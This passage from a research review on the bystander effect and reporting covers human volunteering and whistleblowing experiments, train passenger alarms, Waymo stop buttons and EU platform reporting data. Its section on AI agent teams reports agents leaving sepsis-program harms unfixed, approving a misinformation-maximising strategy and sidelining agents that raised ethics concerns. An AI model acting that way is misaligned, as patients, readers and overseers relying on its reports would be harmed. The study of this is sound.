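Diekmann's formula predicts that fewer than 1% of people in a group of 103 would volunteer at a price of €5, with about an even chance that nobody would. Instead, 21% volunteered, or roughly 22 people, when one would have been enough. Kopányi-Peuker had only one group at each price for the two largest sizes, but so many people volunteered in those groups that their success was not due to luck. The groups of 15 had some luck at the higher price, since at a volunteering rate of 11%, about one in six such groups would be expected to have no volunteer.

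Raising the price of volunteering reduced it noticeably only in groups of three, and even there the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). The risks of reporting may still deter employees in large groups, because a whistleblower can end up much worse off than someone who stays silent, whereas a volunteer in this game took home at least €2.

*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2022) studied the largest teams, and their work closely resembles AI oversight. Hillenbrand and colleagues hired people through an online job platform to read 30 comments from an internet forum, rate the sentiment and say whether each comment contained hate speech. The workers saw an ordinary job advertisement that did not mention an experiment. After the workers finished, the researchers asked each of them to rate 30 more comments for the team. If at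 least one member agreed, everyone on the team would get a bonus of €0.90, as much as they had earned for the first batch. Most workers needed between 7.5 and 15 minutes for a batch.

Among the 2,142 workers who completed the study, 51.4% volunteered in teams of 3, 55.2% in teams of 30 and 52.7% in teams of 300. These differences are well within chance, and an earlier run with 2,733 participants gave nearly identical results. When the bonus depended only on their own work, 68.4% agreed to continue, compared with 27.1% when there was no bonus. So people free-rode somewhat when others could do the job, but no more in teams of 300 than in teams of 3.

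One reason is that workers underestimated the chance that someone else would volunteer. In teams of 300 this was practically certain, but the average worker put the chance at 71%. Most workers who were sure that someone else would volunteer still volunteered themselves, 82% of them in teams of 3 and 62% in teams of 300. Hillenbrand and colleagues think workers did not want to look lazy to the employer or to themselves, even though the researchers had told them that refusing would not affect their rating on the platform.

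Fromell and colleagues similarly found that people who gave money expected more generosity from the others than people who kept it, the opposite of what free-riding would suggest. These findings seem to conflict with the Hamburg experiment, in which people paid less often when they knew that others were willing. The Hamburg result is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because Campos-Mercade took people who had paid and randomly assigned them to one pool or the other. In the other two experiments, people stated their beliefs, and someone who has decided to volunteer may assume that others are like them. Still, the online workers had a real employer, and the wish to do what colleagues do may be stronger in a job than in a laboratory.

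The results from large teams are encouraging for a company that needs just one person to check something, but they also imply a lot of duplicated work. In a team of 300, about 158 people would rate the extra comments when one was enough. A company that received 158 reports of the same fault would have to recognise them as one problem.

### When the person reporting has nothing to gain

In both of the large-group experiments, volunteers secured a payment for themselves as well as for everyone else. Kopányi-Peuker's volunteers agreed more strongly that they had wanted to secure their own earnings than that they had wanted to make everybody better off. By contrast, many people who could report a problem with an AI system would get nothing for it.

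Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, designed a game that separates the two motives. One player, the proposer, divides a pot of money among the others. Only some of them, the insiders, know how big the pot is. The rest, the outsiders, can reject an offer that looks unfair. An insider can pay a small cost to blow the whistle.

If the pot is small, even a fair offer may look stingy to outsiders, who might reject it and lose the insiders money too. An insider therefore has a selfish reason to speak up. If the pot is large, an insider gains nothing by speaking up, so only concern for others could explain doing so. The researchers also varied whether there was one insider or two.

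When only one insider could blow the whistle, close to 60% did, whether the pot was small or large. Adding a second insider did not change that share among people with a selfish reason to speak, although each could have saved the cost by leaving it to the other. Among people whose only motive was altruism, the share fell to 20%.

That fall is large enough that exposure is less likely with two altruistic insiders than with one. If each speaks up 20% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one does is 36%, compared with about 60% for an insider alone. Insiders with a selfish reason still speak up about 60% of the time when there are two of them, so the chance would be 84%. In most of the other experiments, by contrast, extra people made up for each person's reluctance.

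An earlier version of the study, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* (Grimm, Choo and colleagues, 2016), concludes that whistleblowing rules should make sure potential whistleblowers see a benefit for their own group, and need not guard against free-riding among insiders who do. A bug bounty gives such a benefit to the person who reports a flaw. It is much harder to arrange one for an employee whose team would lose a product launch, and perhaps its bonuses, if the report were true. The experiment also tested at most two insiders at a time, so it cannot show whether having a hundred altruistic witnesses would make up for each one's limited willingness to report.

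### How much of this carries over to AI systems

Users of a chatbot, like the listeners in the seizure experiment, know that other people exist but cannot see what those people do. Unlike bystanders in a crowd, they see no calm faces to suggest that nothing is wrong, and they don't risk embarrassing themselves in front of others if they are mistaken. But people in the Copenhagen experiment were also free of both pressures and still held back, so private reporting is unlikely to eliminate the bystander effect.

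People who cannot see what others do also lose a safeguard. In Copenhagen, a bystander who preferred to wait would still help later if nobody else had. Witnesses to a street fight can do the same because they can see whether it is still going on. A chatbot user who closes the window and hopes that somebody else will report the answer never finds out whether anyone did. A user who delays can then easily end up never reporting, so the high rates of eventual help in the timed game may overstate how often people would report an AI system. A company could restore some of the safeguard by showing users whether anyone has reported a fault and whether it is still open.

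Ambiguity is a larger gap between these experiments and AI oversight. The economists told participants exactly what would happen if nobody acted, so they measured willingness to act on a known problem, whereas a biased hiring recommendation looks like any other recommendation. The bystander effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies, but most AI faults do not look dangerous to the people who encounter them. If anything, this suggests the effect would be stronger for AI faults.

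These games also gave no one the chance to raise a false alarm, because a payment always helped a real recipient and a whistleblower always knew the true size of the pot. The experiments are therefore evidence about how often a group of people with the power to act would miss a problem, but not about how many of their reports would be correct. A change that makes people more willing to act, such as a reward, could also increase false alarms, and these results do not show by how much.

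The high rates of volunteering are also partly due to how the researchers asked. Hillenbrand and colleagues asked every worker directly, and Kopányi-Peuker's participants earned nothing if they did not choose within two minutes. Users who ignore a feedback button have usually not considered whether to report anything. The shares who volunteered in these studies, about a fifth or a half, are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many users will report a fault. Asking a sample of users directly whether an answer was wrong would better match the conditions of the experiments.

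There is least evidence on harms that develop slowly inside an organisation. An engineer who suspects that a company is hiding a safety problem may think about it for months, weighing loyalty to colleagues against fairness to the people at risk, whereas a listener in the seizure experiment had only minutes to respond. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, describe whistleblowing as usually planned rather than spontaneous, and say that researchers have hardly studied whether the number of bystanders affects it. Asking employees what they would do is a poor substitute for studying what they do, because the factors that predict an intention to blow the whistle do not always predict doing it.

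## Experiments with teams of AI agents

AI agents are language models that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. They increasingly work in teams, where one agent divides up a job and hands the parts to others. Any of them might notice a problem outside its own part that it could report or fix, though nobody has told it to. Such an agent is a holder in the same sense as a train passenger. If no agent acts, it can be hard to say who should answer for the result. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility becomes spread across owners, users and system designers.

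### Nine agents and a sepsis test

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine running on the same model. A manager agent split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coder agents. The coders could not message one another, but they shared a workspace and had tools for running and editing code. A coder could therefore test the finished program and repair another coder's module, although its task did not require this.

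The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how much to favour one goal over the other, and the researchers used the lone agent's choice as the standard for the team.

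Each arrangement ran about 30 times with each of five Claude models made by Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's, missing 16 to 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

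### Testing, noticing and fixing

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had seen it fail patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Some agents that saw a failure wrote that a particular colleague should deal with it, some argued that it needed no fixing, and some carried on without comment.

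With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program less often than lone agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, at least one agent noticed harm in an average of 27% of the ordinary team's sepsis runs.

These figures count a run if any of the nine agents acted, so they correspond to the chance that anyone in a group of bystanders helps, rather than the chance that each person does. In most of the human experiments, the group's chance stayed about the same or rose as groups grew, but here it was lower for the team than for one agent. A likely reason is that every listener in Darley and Latané's experiment heard the same seizure, whereas a coder would see the program fail only if it ran the whole program, which was outside its task. Copies of one model may also tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If so,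 adding an eighth coder raises the chance that at least one chooses differently by less than adding an eighth person would.

The researchers then used 1,054 runs to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. On average, a lone agent scored 24.1 points higher than the ordinary team. The difference fell to 18.4 points after allowing for whether any agent had tested the program, to 16.8 after also allowing for whether any had noticed harm, and to 3.9 after also allowing for attempted fixes. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, and most of the reduction came with attempted fixes.

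The researchers caution that the 84% share is a statistical association, not a causal one. They controlled how each team was organised but not whether its agents tested or fixed anything. The annotating model also received each run's final score before the transcripts. It had to back each finding with a quotation, but a score showing that a program had missed most of its patients could still have influenced what the model counted as an attempted fix.

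Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, which they define as agents failing in a team to prevent a harm they would prevent alone. This definition is based on behaviour rather than blame, unlike the one in Naumov and Tao's theorem, and it does not require the agents to feel anything. Developers often want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also do damage. Asking agents how responsible they consider themselves would probably not help predict what they do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a study of decisions made in pairs, found that the responsibility agents attributed had little connection with how they compromised.

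### Three ways to assign responsibility

The researchers tried three ways of making someone responsible for the whole program. In the first, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any safety problem it saw, whichever module it came from. In the second, any coder that found a safety concern had to pass it to the manager, who decided what to do. In the third, the manager named one coder safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file.

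Only naming a lead came close to working reliably. Giving all eight coders the same instruction was not enough, perhaps because each could still leave the testing to the others. Requiring coders to escalate concerns also failed. It did not oblige them to look for any, and a coder that never ran the complete program would have had little to report.

The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. The column for one agent alone shows the gain that the other arrangements had to match.

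| Model | One agent alone | Team with group chat | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 |

The group chat is the closest of these to an optional power to report. All nine agents could post to it, and one of its uses was flagging problems. It closed most of the gap with Mythos Preview, less than half with Opus 4.7, and none with Opus 4.6. Some of the benefit may have come from better coordination, because the manager also used the chat to explain how the modules fitted together.

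Having agents review one another's code was unreliable as well, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

The safety document stated the system's safety requirements. The manager wrote it before dividing up the work and shared it with every coder. It raised the score by 15 points on average, but teams that had it did not test the program or notice harm more often than teams without it. The researchers infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules. A safety lead helped mainly through testing and fixing, so the two measures complemented each other. With both, the team beat the lone agent on four of the five models and came within 7 points on the fifth.

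A program that treated everybody would catch every case, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better program. The lead and the document moved teams back towards the balance a lone agent would strike, and sometimes well past it.

### Weaker support from a news recommender

In a second task, the agents built a program to choose 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The goals were to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and to attract five million views. A full list could meet neither goal, because only 45 articles were genuine, which made at least 10% of the list misinformation, and the 50 most-viewed articles drew only about 4.3 million views.

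Teams also did worse than lone agents on the news task, but the ranking of the models changed. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer who had tested Mythos Preview teams only on news would not have expected their larger gap on sepsis.

Testing, noticing and fixing explained 16% of the average gap on this task, and that could be due to chance. At least one agent noticed harm in about 7% of the ordinary team's runs, but none did in the runs with Mythos Preview. Naming a safety lead added 1.5 points on average. The lead and the document together added 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for working alone.

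An earlier experiment on a version of the same task suggests that teams might also lose track of requirements when they divide up work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), lone agents using Opus 4.1 mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always left the safeguards out. When a manager divided up the work, requirements that it had not written into a coder's task tended to disappear. A coder in that position has lost sight of the requirement that would make the result a problem, which is different from leaving a known problem to somebody else.

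### What happens when an agent objects

Shen and colleagues also studied ten consulting jobs, each modelled on conduct that a US regulator had penalised. In one, the agents had to advise a regional bank on how to increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory loans. The agents in the consultancy worked together by email, and some raised ethical concerns. Agents busy with narrower tasks ignored these messages and then left the senders out of later emails.

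A lone agent that refuses to write a proposal stops the job. In a team, the other agents carry on, so each agent has at most the power to report. Refusals explained about 22% of the difference in ethics scores between lone agents and teams. The rest remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did the job requested. They relied mainly on an AI grader, but human raters who judged 74 of the proposals found the same difference, with average scores of 0.72 for lone agents and 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

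Reviewers in the software team had the formal power to reject work but rarely used it. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent whose approval was required had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

An objection had more effect when the agent making it had authority. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the consulting jobs after adding an ethics lead that was outside the chain of command and had explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this raised the team's ethics score above the lone agent's.

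The results vary a good deal between models. With Opus 4.5, Shen and colleagues found that the gap almost vanished in the consulting and sepsis tasks but persisted in the news task. They found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, but neither was a good test, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, so the evidence that a safety lead helps comes from one family of models.

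### Going along with the group

Agents may also stay quiet because the others seem to agree. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a puzzle they could solve using a set of logs. The prompt always included a wrong answer. In some versions, the researchers also invented two or more AI auditors and told the model that these auditors had unanimously agreed on that answer.

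GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% with no auditors to 23% with two when the puzzle was placed among software bug reports, and from 98% to 9% when it was placed among ordinary conversations. Gemini's fell to 59% at worst, and Claude's did not fall at all. Adding more auditors usually did not lower accuracy further, and accuracy often recovered somewhat. Accuracy fell more when every auditor came from the model's own family than when the group was mixed, which is a concern for teams built from copies of one model.

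Despite its title, the study measures conformity in reasoning. No model could report a problem or leave one for somebody else to report. The version closest to the bystander experiments mentioned one auditor and gave no agreed answer. It changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and setting. The exception was GPT-5.4 in the ordinary conversations setting, where accuracy dropped from 98% to 25%. The results bear more on whether a model recognises a problem when everyone else appears untroubled, which comes before deciding whether to report it.

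A direct counterpart to the human experiments would vary only the number of agents that see the same emergency. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests whether AI agents reproduce classic findings in psychology, lists a bystander experiment among its next steps. Its results so far are a reason not to assume the outcome, since a single sentence describing an agent's persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect.

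When Srinivasan and colleagues went from one agent to nine, they also divided up the work, which may matter more than the number of agents. Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how the consultancies were organised. Both groups built their tasks around a conflict between safety and profit, so their results provide little evidence about how often agents would overlook harm in everyday work or raise alarms about sound work.

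### A hotline for AI agents

Agents that find a problem may soon be able to report it outside their own team. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle and that their digital environments should allow it. The AI Contact Hotline, an optional channel for such reports, opened in September 2026. That month, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) described two new hotlines where agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a hotline address on an online profile and asks that only AIs use it.

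No one appears to have published figures on how many reports such hotlines have received or how many were accurate. An outside hotline could help an agent whose colleagues ignore its emails, if the agent has internet access and its instructions allow it to disclose the work. A hotline would have done little for the sepsis teams, because in nearly three-quarters of their runs no agent noticed any harm to report.

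## Operating records of passenger alarms on trains and in driverless cars

Passenger alarms on trains have a far longer record than hotlines for AI agents. In 1864, Franz Müller murdered Thomas Briggs on a train near Hackney, London, the first murder on a British railway. Parliament responded with an 1868 Act that gave passengers the power to alert the crew but no duty to do so. Railways have since published counts of how often people raise the alarm, but these are more useful for measuring delays than for judging how often a passenger was right.

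### How often passengers use the alarm

The broadest count comes from the Rail Delivery Group, which represents British train operators. It recorded just over 7,000 alarms in the year to August 2017 and more than 8,500 in the year to August 2019, and the resulting delays grew by a third. Rail users blamed crowded trains and a lack of help for disabled people, which suggests that some passengers pull the handle because they have no other way to reach staff.

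No later national total appears to be public. Two operators gave figures to the local press while asking passengers to keep the alarm for emergencies. Greater Anglia's appeared in the East Anglian Daily Times, and South Western Railway's, which seem to be the newest in Britain, appeared in The Guildford Dragon's *30 hours of Rail Delays Caused By Incorrect Use of Passenger Alarms* (2022). Singapore's Ministry of Transport covered the platform plungers that stop trains in its *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Activation of Emergency Stop Plungers* (2022). Indian railways report how many people they catch misusing the alarm chain, as in The Patriot's *Over 5,100 people held for misuse of alarm chain in Delhi Divison* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Central Railway Registers Over 11,000 Cases Of Alarm Chain Misuse*.

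| Railway and period | What the figure counts | Number | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, year to August 2019 | All passenger, door and emergency alarms | More than 8,500 | More than 174,000 minutes | Rail Delivery Group |
| Greater Anglia, 1 April to 4 September 2021 | All passenger alarms | 89, of which 13% came from passengers who wanted help | 1,032 minutes | East Anglian Daily Times |
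| South Western Railway, December 2021 to May 2022 | Alarms the operator considered incorrect | 176 | 1,825 minutes | The Guildford Dragon |
| Singapore, four years to November 2022 | All uses of platform plungers | 2 to 3 a month, about 60% of them for non-emergencies | Typically under 5 minutes each | Singapore's Ministry of Transport |
| Central Railway, India, April 2023 to June 2024 | Registered cases of misuse | 11,434 | Not given | The Free Press Journal |
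| Delhi Division, India, 2025 | People arrested for misuse | 5,180 | Not given | The Patriot |

On Singapore's figures, there were about three needless stops for every two useful ones, and each was short. Greater Anglia lost more time for each useful alarm. If only the 13% of alarms from passengers who wanted help were useful, there were about 12 useful alarms and 77 needless ones. Assuming every alarm caused the same delay, the needless ones caused roughly 900 minutes of delay, or 75 minutes for each useful alarm.

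### What the figures leave out

Nobody counts the uneventful journeys needed to work out a false alarm rate, but the British total gives an upper limit. Passengers were making roughly 1.7 billion rail journeys a year at the time, so even if all 8,500 alarms had been false, there would have been one for every 200,000 journeys. At that rate, a train with 500 passengers would have a false alarm about once in 400 trips.

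Precision, the share of alarms that concern a real problem, depends on how the operator labels them. According to the East Anglian Daily Times, Greater Anglia classed most of its 89 alarms as "malicious". Card-Jones, in *Greater Anglia trains suffers 17 hours of rail delays*, reported the same totals but called only "many" of the alarms malicious and 13% genuine. A passenger can want help without being in an emergency, or can set off the alarm in an accessible toilet without malice, mistaking it for the flush.

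Railways also disagree about whether passengers should use the alarm when someone falls ill, so the same pull could be proper use on one railway and misuse on another. Indian railways list health emergencies among the valid reasons to pull the chain. Greater Anglia asks passengers who fall ill to wait for the next station, because medical help may have trouble reaching a stopped train. If their life is in danger, it asks them to call an ambulance and tell staff.

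Dorset View (2022) describes four "incorrect" alarms on South Western Railway. One passenger had left luggage on a platform, another claimed to have dropped a phone out of the window, and a third felt anxious. The fourth alarm, about an unattended bag, delayed the train by 17 minutes, more than twice as long as any of the others. The operator would presumably have called the decision to raise that alarm correct if the bag had contained a bomb.

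Arrests are an even poorer guide, because they leave out everyone who pulled the chain for a good reason and everyone who got away. In Central Railway's Bhusaval division, 96 people were apprehended for every 100 misuse cases, compared with only 59 in its Solapur division. Two divisions with equal misuse could therefore report very different numbers of arrests. Delhi Division averaged about 430 arrests a month in 2025 and 370 a month in the first four months of 2026, which might mean that fewer people misused the chain or that the railway caught fewer of them.

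Many of the people arrested had not made a mistake about danger. Northern Railway, which includes Delhi Division, complains that passengers who are late or want to get on or off between scheduled stops are stopping trains. Better information would not change their behaviour, though it might help someone who honestly misjudges a smell. A count that combines deliberate misuse with honest mistakes gives little idea of how well passengers recognise emergencies.

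None of these records include misses, the cases where a passenger should have raised the alarm but did not. If nobody pulls the handle, the log has no entry, whether the journey was uneventful or a passenger smelled smoke and left it to somebody else. Misses usually come to light only after a disaster, such as the derailment at Eschede in Germany in 1998. A count of alarms also does not show how well staff responded, which was the problem at Clapham Common in London in 2023. Greater Anglia asked passengers to text the police if they saw anyone misuse the alarm, but passengers have little reason to report their own failure to raise it. If the number of alarms falls after such a campaign, the operator cannot tell whether the campaign deterred pranksters or people with real concerns.

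### From stopping the train to telling the driver

Britain's earliest alarm was a cord that ran along the outside of the carriages to a bell on the locomotive. When the bell rang, the driver decided what to do. After an Act of 1889 made automatic brakes compulsory, railways modified the equipment so that a pull applied the brakes, and passengers who could previously only report a problem could now stop the train. On most British trains built since the 1980s, the handle sounds an alarm in the cab, and the driver has about three seconds to press a button that keeps the brakes off. The driver can then speak to the passenger over an intercom and choose where to stop.

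Fires in tunnels gave railways a stronger reason than needless stops to involve the driver again. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Accident Investigation Report No. 4150* describes a fire under a passenger train between New York and New Jersey in May 1969. Some passengers left the burning car and told a crew member. Another passenger, unaware that the crew had been told, pulled the signal cord to alert them, and others did the same. The driver had already noticed an electrical fault and planned to stop once the train was out of the tunnel. But the cord sounded two short blasts, the signal for an immediate stop, which the driver had to obey.

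The train halted 1.3 kilometres short of the exit. Smoke injured 36 people, and another train struck and killed a passenger who was walking out. The cord could only sound an alarm in the cab, but the operating rules required the train to stop when it sounded. Even the crew, who had a duty to respond, relied on one another to act. A crew member at the back of the train did not call for rescue, apparently because he believed that his colleagues would, and the fire brigade was first called about 25 minutes after the train had stopped.

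After a fire at Japan's Sakuragi-cho station in 1951 killed 106 people who could not get out of their train, the national railway installed emergency door handles. The Failure Knowledge Database's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima* describes how passengers used those handles in 1962, after a collision that had injured only 25 people. They climbed down and walked along the neighbouring track. Two signal operators nearby were too busy confirming the accident and reporting it to their manager to stop the next train, which arrived almost six minutes later. The accident killed 160 people. The railway had told staff not to stop trains unless it was absolutely necessary, but afterwards it told them to stop trains as soon as any accident happened.

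That policy made the next disaster worse. In 1972, passengers on an overnight express told the conductor that the dining car was on fire. The train was inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long, and the conductor arranged an emergency stop, as the manual required. Thirty people died of carbon monoxide poisoning, according to the Failure Knowledge Database's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*. Three years earlier, another express had caught fire in the same tunnel, but its driver kept going until the train was outside, and nobody was hurt. After the 1972 fire, the railway changed the manual so that a burning train would leave the tunnel before stopping.

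In both 1969 and 1972, the passengers were right about the fire. The harm came from a response that the railway had fixed in advance without allowing for where the train might be. In *Sicherheitsaspekte bei der S-Bahn und der U-Bahn in München*, Runge (2011) asked the government of Bavaria about tunnel safety, and the operators of Munich's trains explained how they now avoid this. On the underground, an override disables the passenger brake while a train is in a tunnel. The operator's tests had indicated that smoke from an advanced fire would spread too fast for everyone to escape, so a burning train has to reach the next station. On the suburban railway, the driver can delay the passenger brake until the train is out of the tunnel.

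Leaving the decision to staff is also risky, because they may wait too long for proof. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* reports that Japanese railway companies all urged drivers not to stop in tunnels or on bridges, but that one company, JR Hokkaido, also required staff to see a fire before treating an incident as one. That rule delayed the evacuation of a train that had filled with smoke.

### What happens if the driver does not answer

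European rules now combine the power to stop a train with the power to report a problem. EU law on new mainline trains (EUR-Lex, 2025) and the accompanying technical standard, *Railway applications* (CEN, 2022), set out what happens when a passenger pulls the alarm handle.

1. The handle locks in place, and within a second a light flashes and a sound plays beside it. Passengers cannot cancel the alarm.
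2. Within two seconds, a light and a sound alert the driver.
3. If the train is standing at a platform or leaving one, it brakes at once, and the driver cannot release the brakes until it has stopped.
4. Anywhere else, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm. If the driver does nothing, the train begins to brake.
5. If the driver acknowledges the alarm, the train can continue to a safer place. The light beside the passenger stops flashing and stays on, and the driver can open a voice link to the passenger or, on some trains, to other staff.

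The immediate stop at a platform suits the emergencies most likely to happen there. If a departing train is dragging someone whose coat has caught in a door, ten seconds is too long to wait, and stopping beside a platform is rarely dangerous. If a train cannot detect the platform, under the standard it counts as having left after about 100 metres or 16 seconds.

Between stations, the ten-second limit protects passengers from a driver who cannot respond. On a suburban train in Germany's Rhine-Neckar region in 2015, the driver lost consciousness but still happened to operate the device that checks whether a driver is alert. Passengers noticed, but away from platforms their handle only set off a light and a sound in the cab, so they could not stop the train. Under the current rule, the train would have braked automatically. The law also requires the handle to apply the brakes directly if the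 alarm system has failed or staff have switched it off.

An AI deployer could adopt a similar default, with an agent pausing at a safe point if nobody on duty acknowledges a serious report in time. On trains, the default protects passengers when the driver doesn't respond to an alarm, but not when the driver misjudges the danger. A driver can press a button to acknowledge the alarm and keep going, and can also override the automatic brakes after they have started. Other passengers cannot restart the countdown by pulling more handles, because the system automatically acknowledges every further alarm until the crew have reset them all.

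Passengers on the New York train pulled the cord partly because they could not tell whether the crew knew about the fire. The light beside the handle may also reduce this uncertainty. When it changes from flashing to steady, everyone nearby can see that someone has raised the alarm and the driver has received it.

Some urban trains have no driver to receive an alarm. *Railway applications*, iTeh Standards' summary of a separate standard for urban rail, allows for a voice channel to either a driver or a control centre. Driverless taxis also rely on remote staff but give the passenger more direct control.

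### Stop buttons in driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, gives riders a "Pull over" button in its app and under the cabin preferences on the car's screen, according to its help page *In-car features*. When a rider taps it, the car looks for a safe place to stop unless the rider cancels the request. Someone from Waymo's support team may call to check that everything is all right, except at the very end of a ride.

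On a train between stations, the driver hears the alarm and then decides whether to stop, whereas a Waymo starts looking for a place to stop before any member of staff has asked why. Waymo can do this because a needless stop mostly inconveniences the rider who requested it. Waymo presents the button as an ordinary way to end a ride early, and riders don't need an emergency to use it.

However, the button is less independent than a train's handle. The car chooses where to stop, and Waymo allows riders to use only the screens, seats and windows. If the car has misjudged the road, the rider apparently has to rely on the same driving system to find and reach a safe place. A train's handle does not depend on the judgement of a driver who has collapsed. It is also easier to find, because EU law requires a clearly visible alarm in every passenger compartment, while a frightened rider may not think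 to look for Waymo's button under cabin preferences. Another version of Waymo's instructions describes a button on the passenger screen without mentioning a menu.

Riders can also ask for help without stopping the car. In *Contact Support*, Waymo promises to answer at any hour, and riders can get through with a button on the car's screen, by phone or by chat. After passengers complained of threats and harassment, Waymo told Jalopnik that riders can call 911 through the app, which also sends the support team an urgent notification (*Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*). Riders can also change their destination. If the threat comes from people in the street, this may be safer than pulling over, just as stopping a train may not help when there is a fire in a tunnel.

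Little is known about how well the support team responds. In *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn't Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic*, Samuels reports one rider's complaint that the staff who answered had "no sense of care or urgency". We can't tell from one complaint how common this is. Waymo does not appear to have published how often riders press "Pull over", how often they call for help or how long they wait for an answer.

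Even a count of button presses would not show how many riders had noticed dangerous driving, because some would have pressed the button only to get out early. Support staff could separate the two groups by asking riders why they stopped the car, and Waymo could then compare their answers with the car's record of the drive.

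## Operating records of user reports on online platforms and chatbots

Online platforms keep fuller records than railways, because a company that receives a report about a post also records what it decided. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish totals, in a common format since the second half of 2025. The figures cover millions of reports that nobody was obliged to make. They are better evidence of how platforms respond than of how often the reports were right.

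### From the button to the decision

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give anyone an easy electronic way to notify them of content they consider illegal. Article 22 creates trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has certified as expert, careful and independent of the platforms. Online platforms must deal with trusted flaggers' notices first, which Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) call a "fast-lane" in *There is literally zero funding*. Trusted flaggers have no duty to flag any particular post, but they must publish a yearly account of their notices, and the regulator can withdraw their status if those notices are inaccurate.

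Under Article 23, a platform must warn anyone who frequently submits clearly unfounded notices and then stop processing their notices for a time.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, describes how Facebook handles legal notices. A reviewer first checks the post against Facebook's own rules and removes it if it breaks them. If it doesn't, the reviewer considers whether it is illegal, and Facebook may block it in the country concerned. The person who reported it learns the outcome and can ask for another review. The median time to action was 9.2 hours for ordinary notices and 8.4 hours for notices from trusted flaggers, which get priority.

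Platforms also have an ordinary report button for posts that break their own rules, whether or not the posts are illegal. Snapchat users sent 22.1 million such reports worldwide in the second half of 2025, according to Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026). When Snap acted on a report, it typically did so within about a minute, a speed it attributes to better prioritisation and automation.

### Notices received and acted on

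*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports in the common format from eight large social media platforms. The table shows how many times four of these platforms acted against content or accounts in the EU in the second half of 2025, and what prompted them to act.

| Platform | Notice from an ordinary user or organisation | Notice from a trusted flagger | Platform's own initiative |
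|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 1,116 | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 120 | 258.7 million |
| X | 388,095 | 922 | 20.9 million |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 84 | 30.0 million, excluding advertisements |

These counts of actions do not show what share of notices platforms acted on, because one notice can concern several posts and several notices can concern the same post. The counts are also only roughly reliable. Platforms must also log each decision in a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues found that the database often disagrees with the reported counts. YouTube reported 84 actions after notices from trusted flaggers but logged one. X reported 388,095 actions after ordinary notices but logged none.

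Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 predates the common format but does give outcomes. Users submitted 653,888 legal notices, and Facebook removed or blocked the content in 19% of cases. Trusted flaggers submitted 401 notices, and Facebook acted on 79%. The 79% excludes 339 notices that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram because of a technical fault. None of these led to action, so if all of them were about Facebook, the share would fall to 43%.

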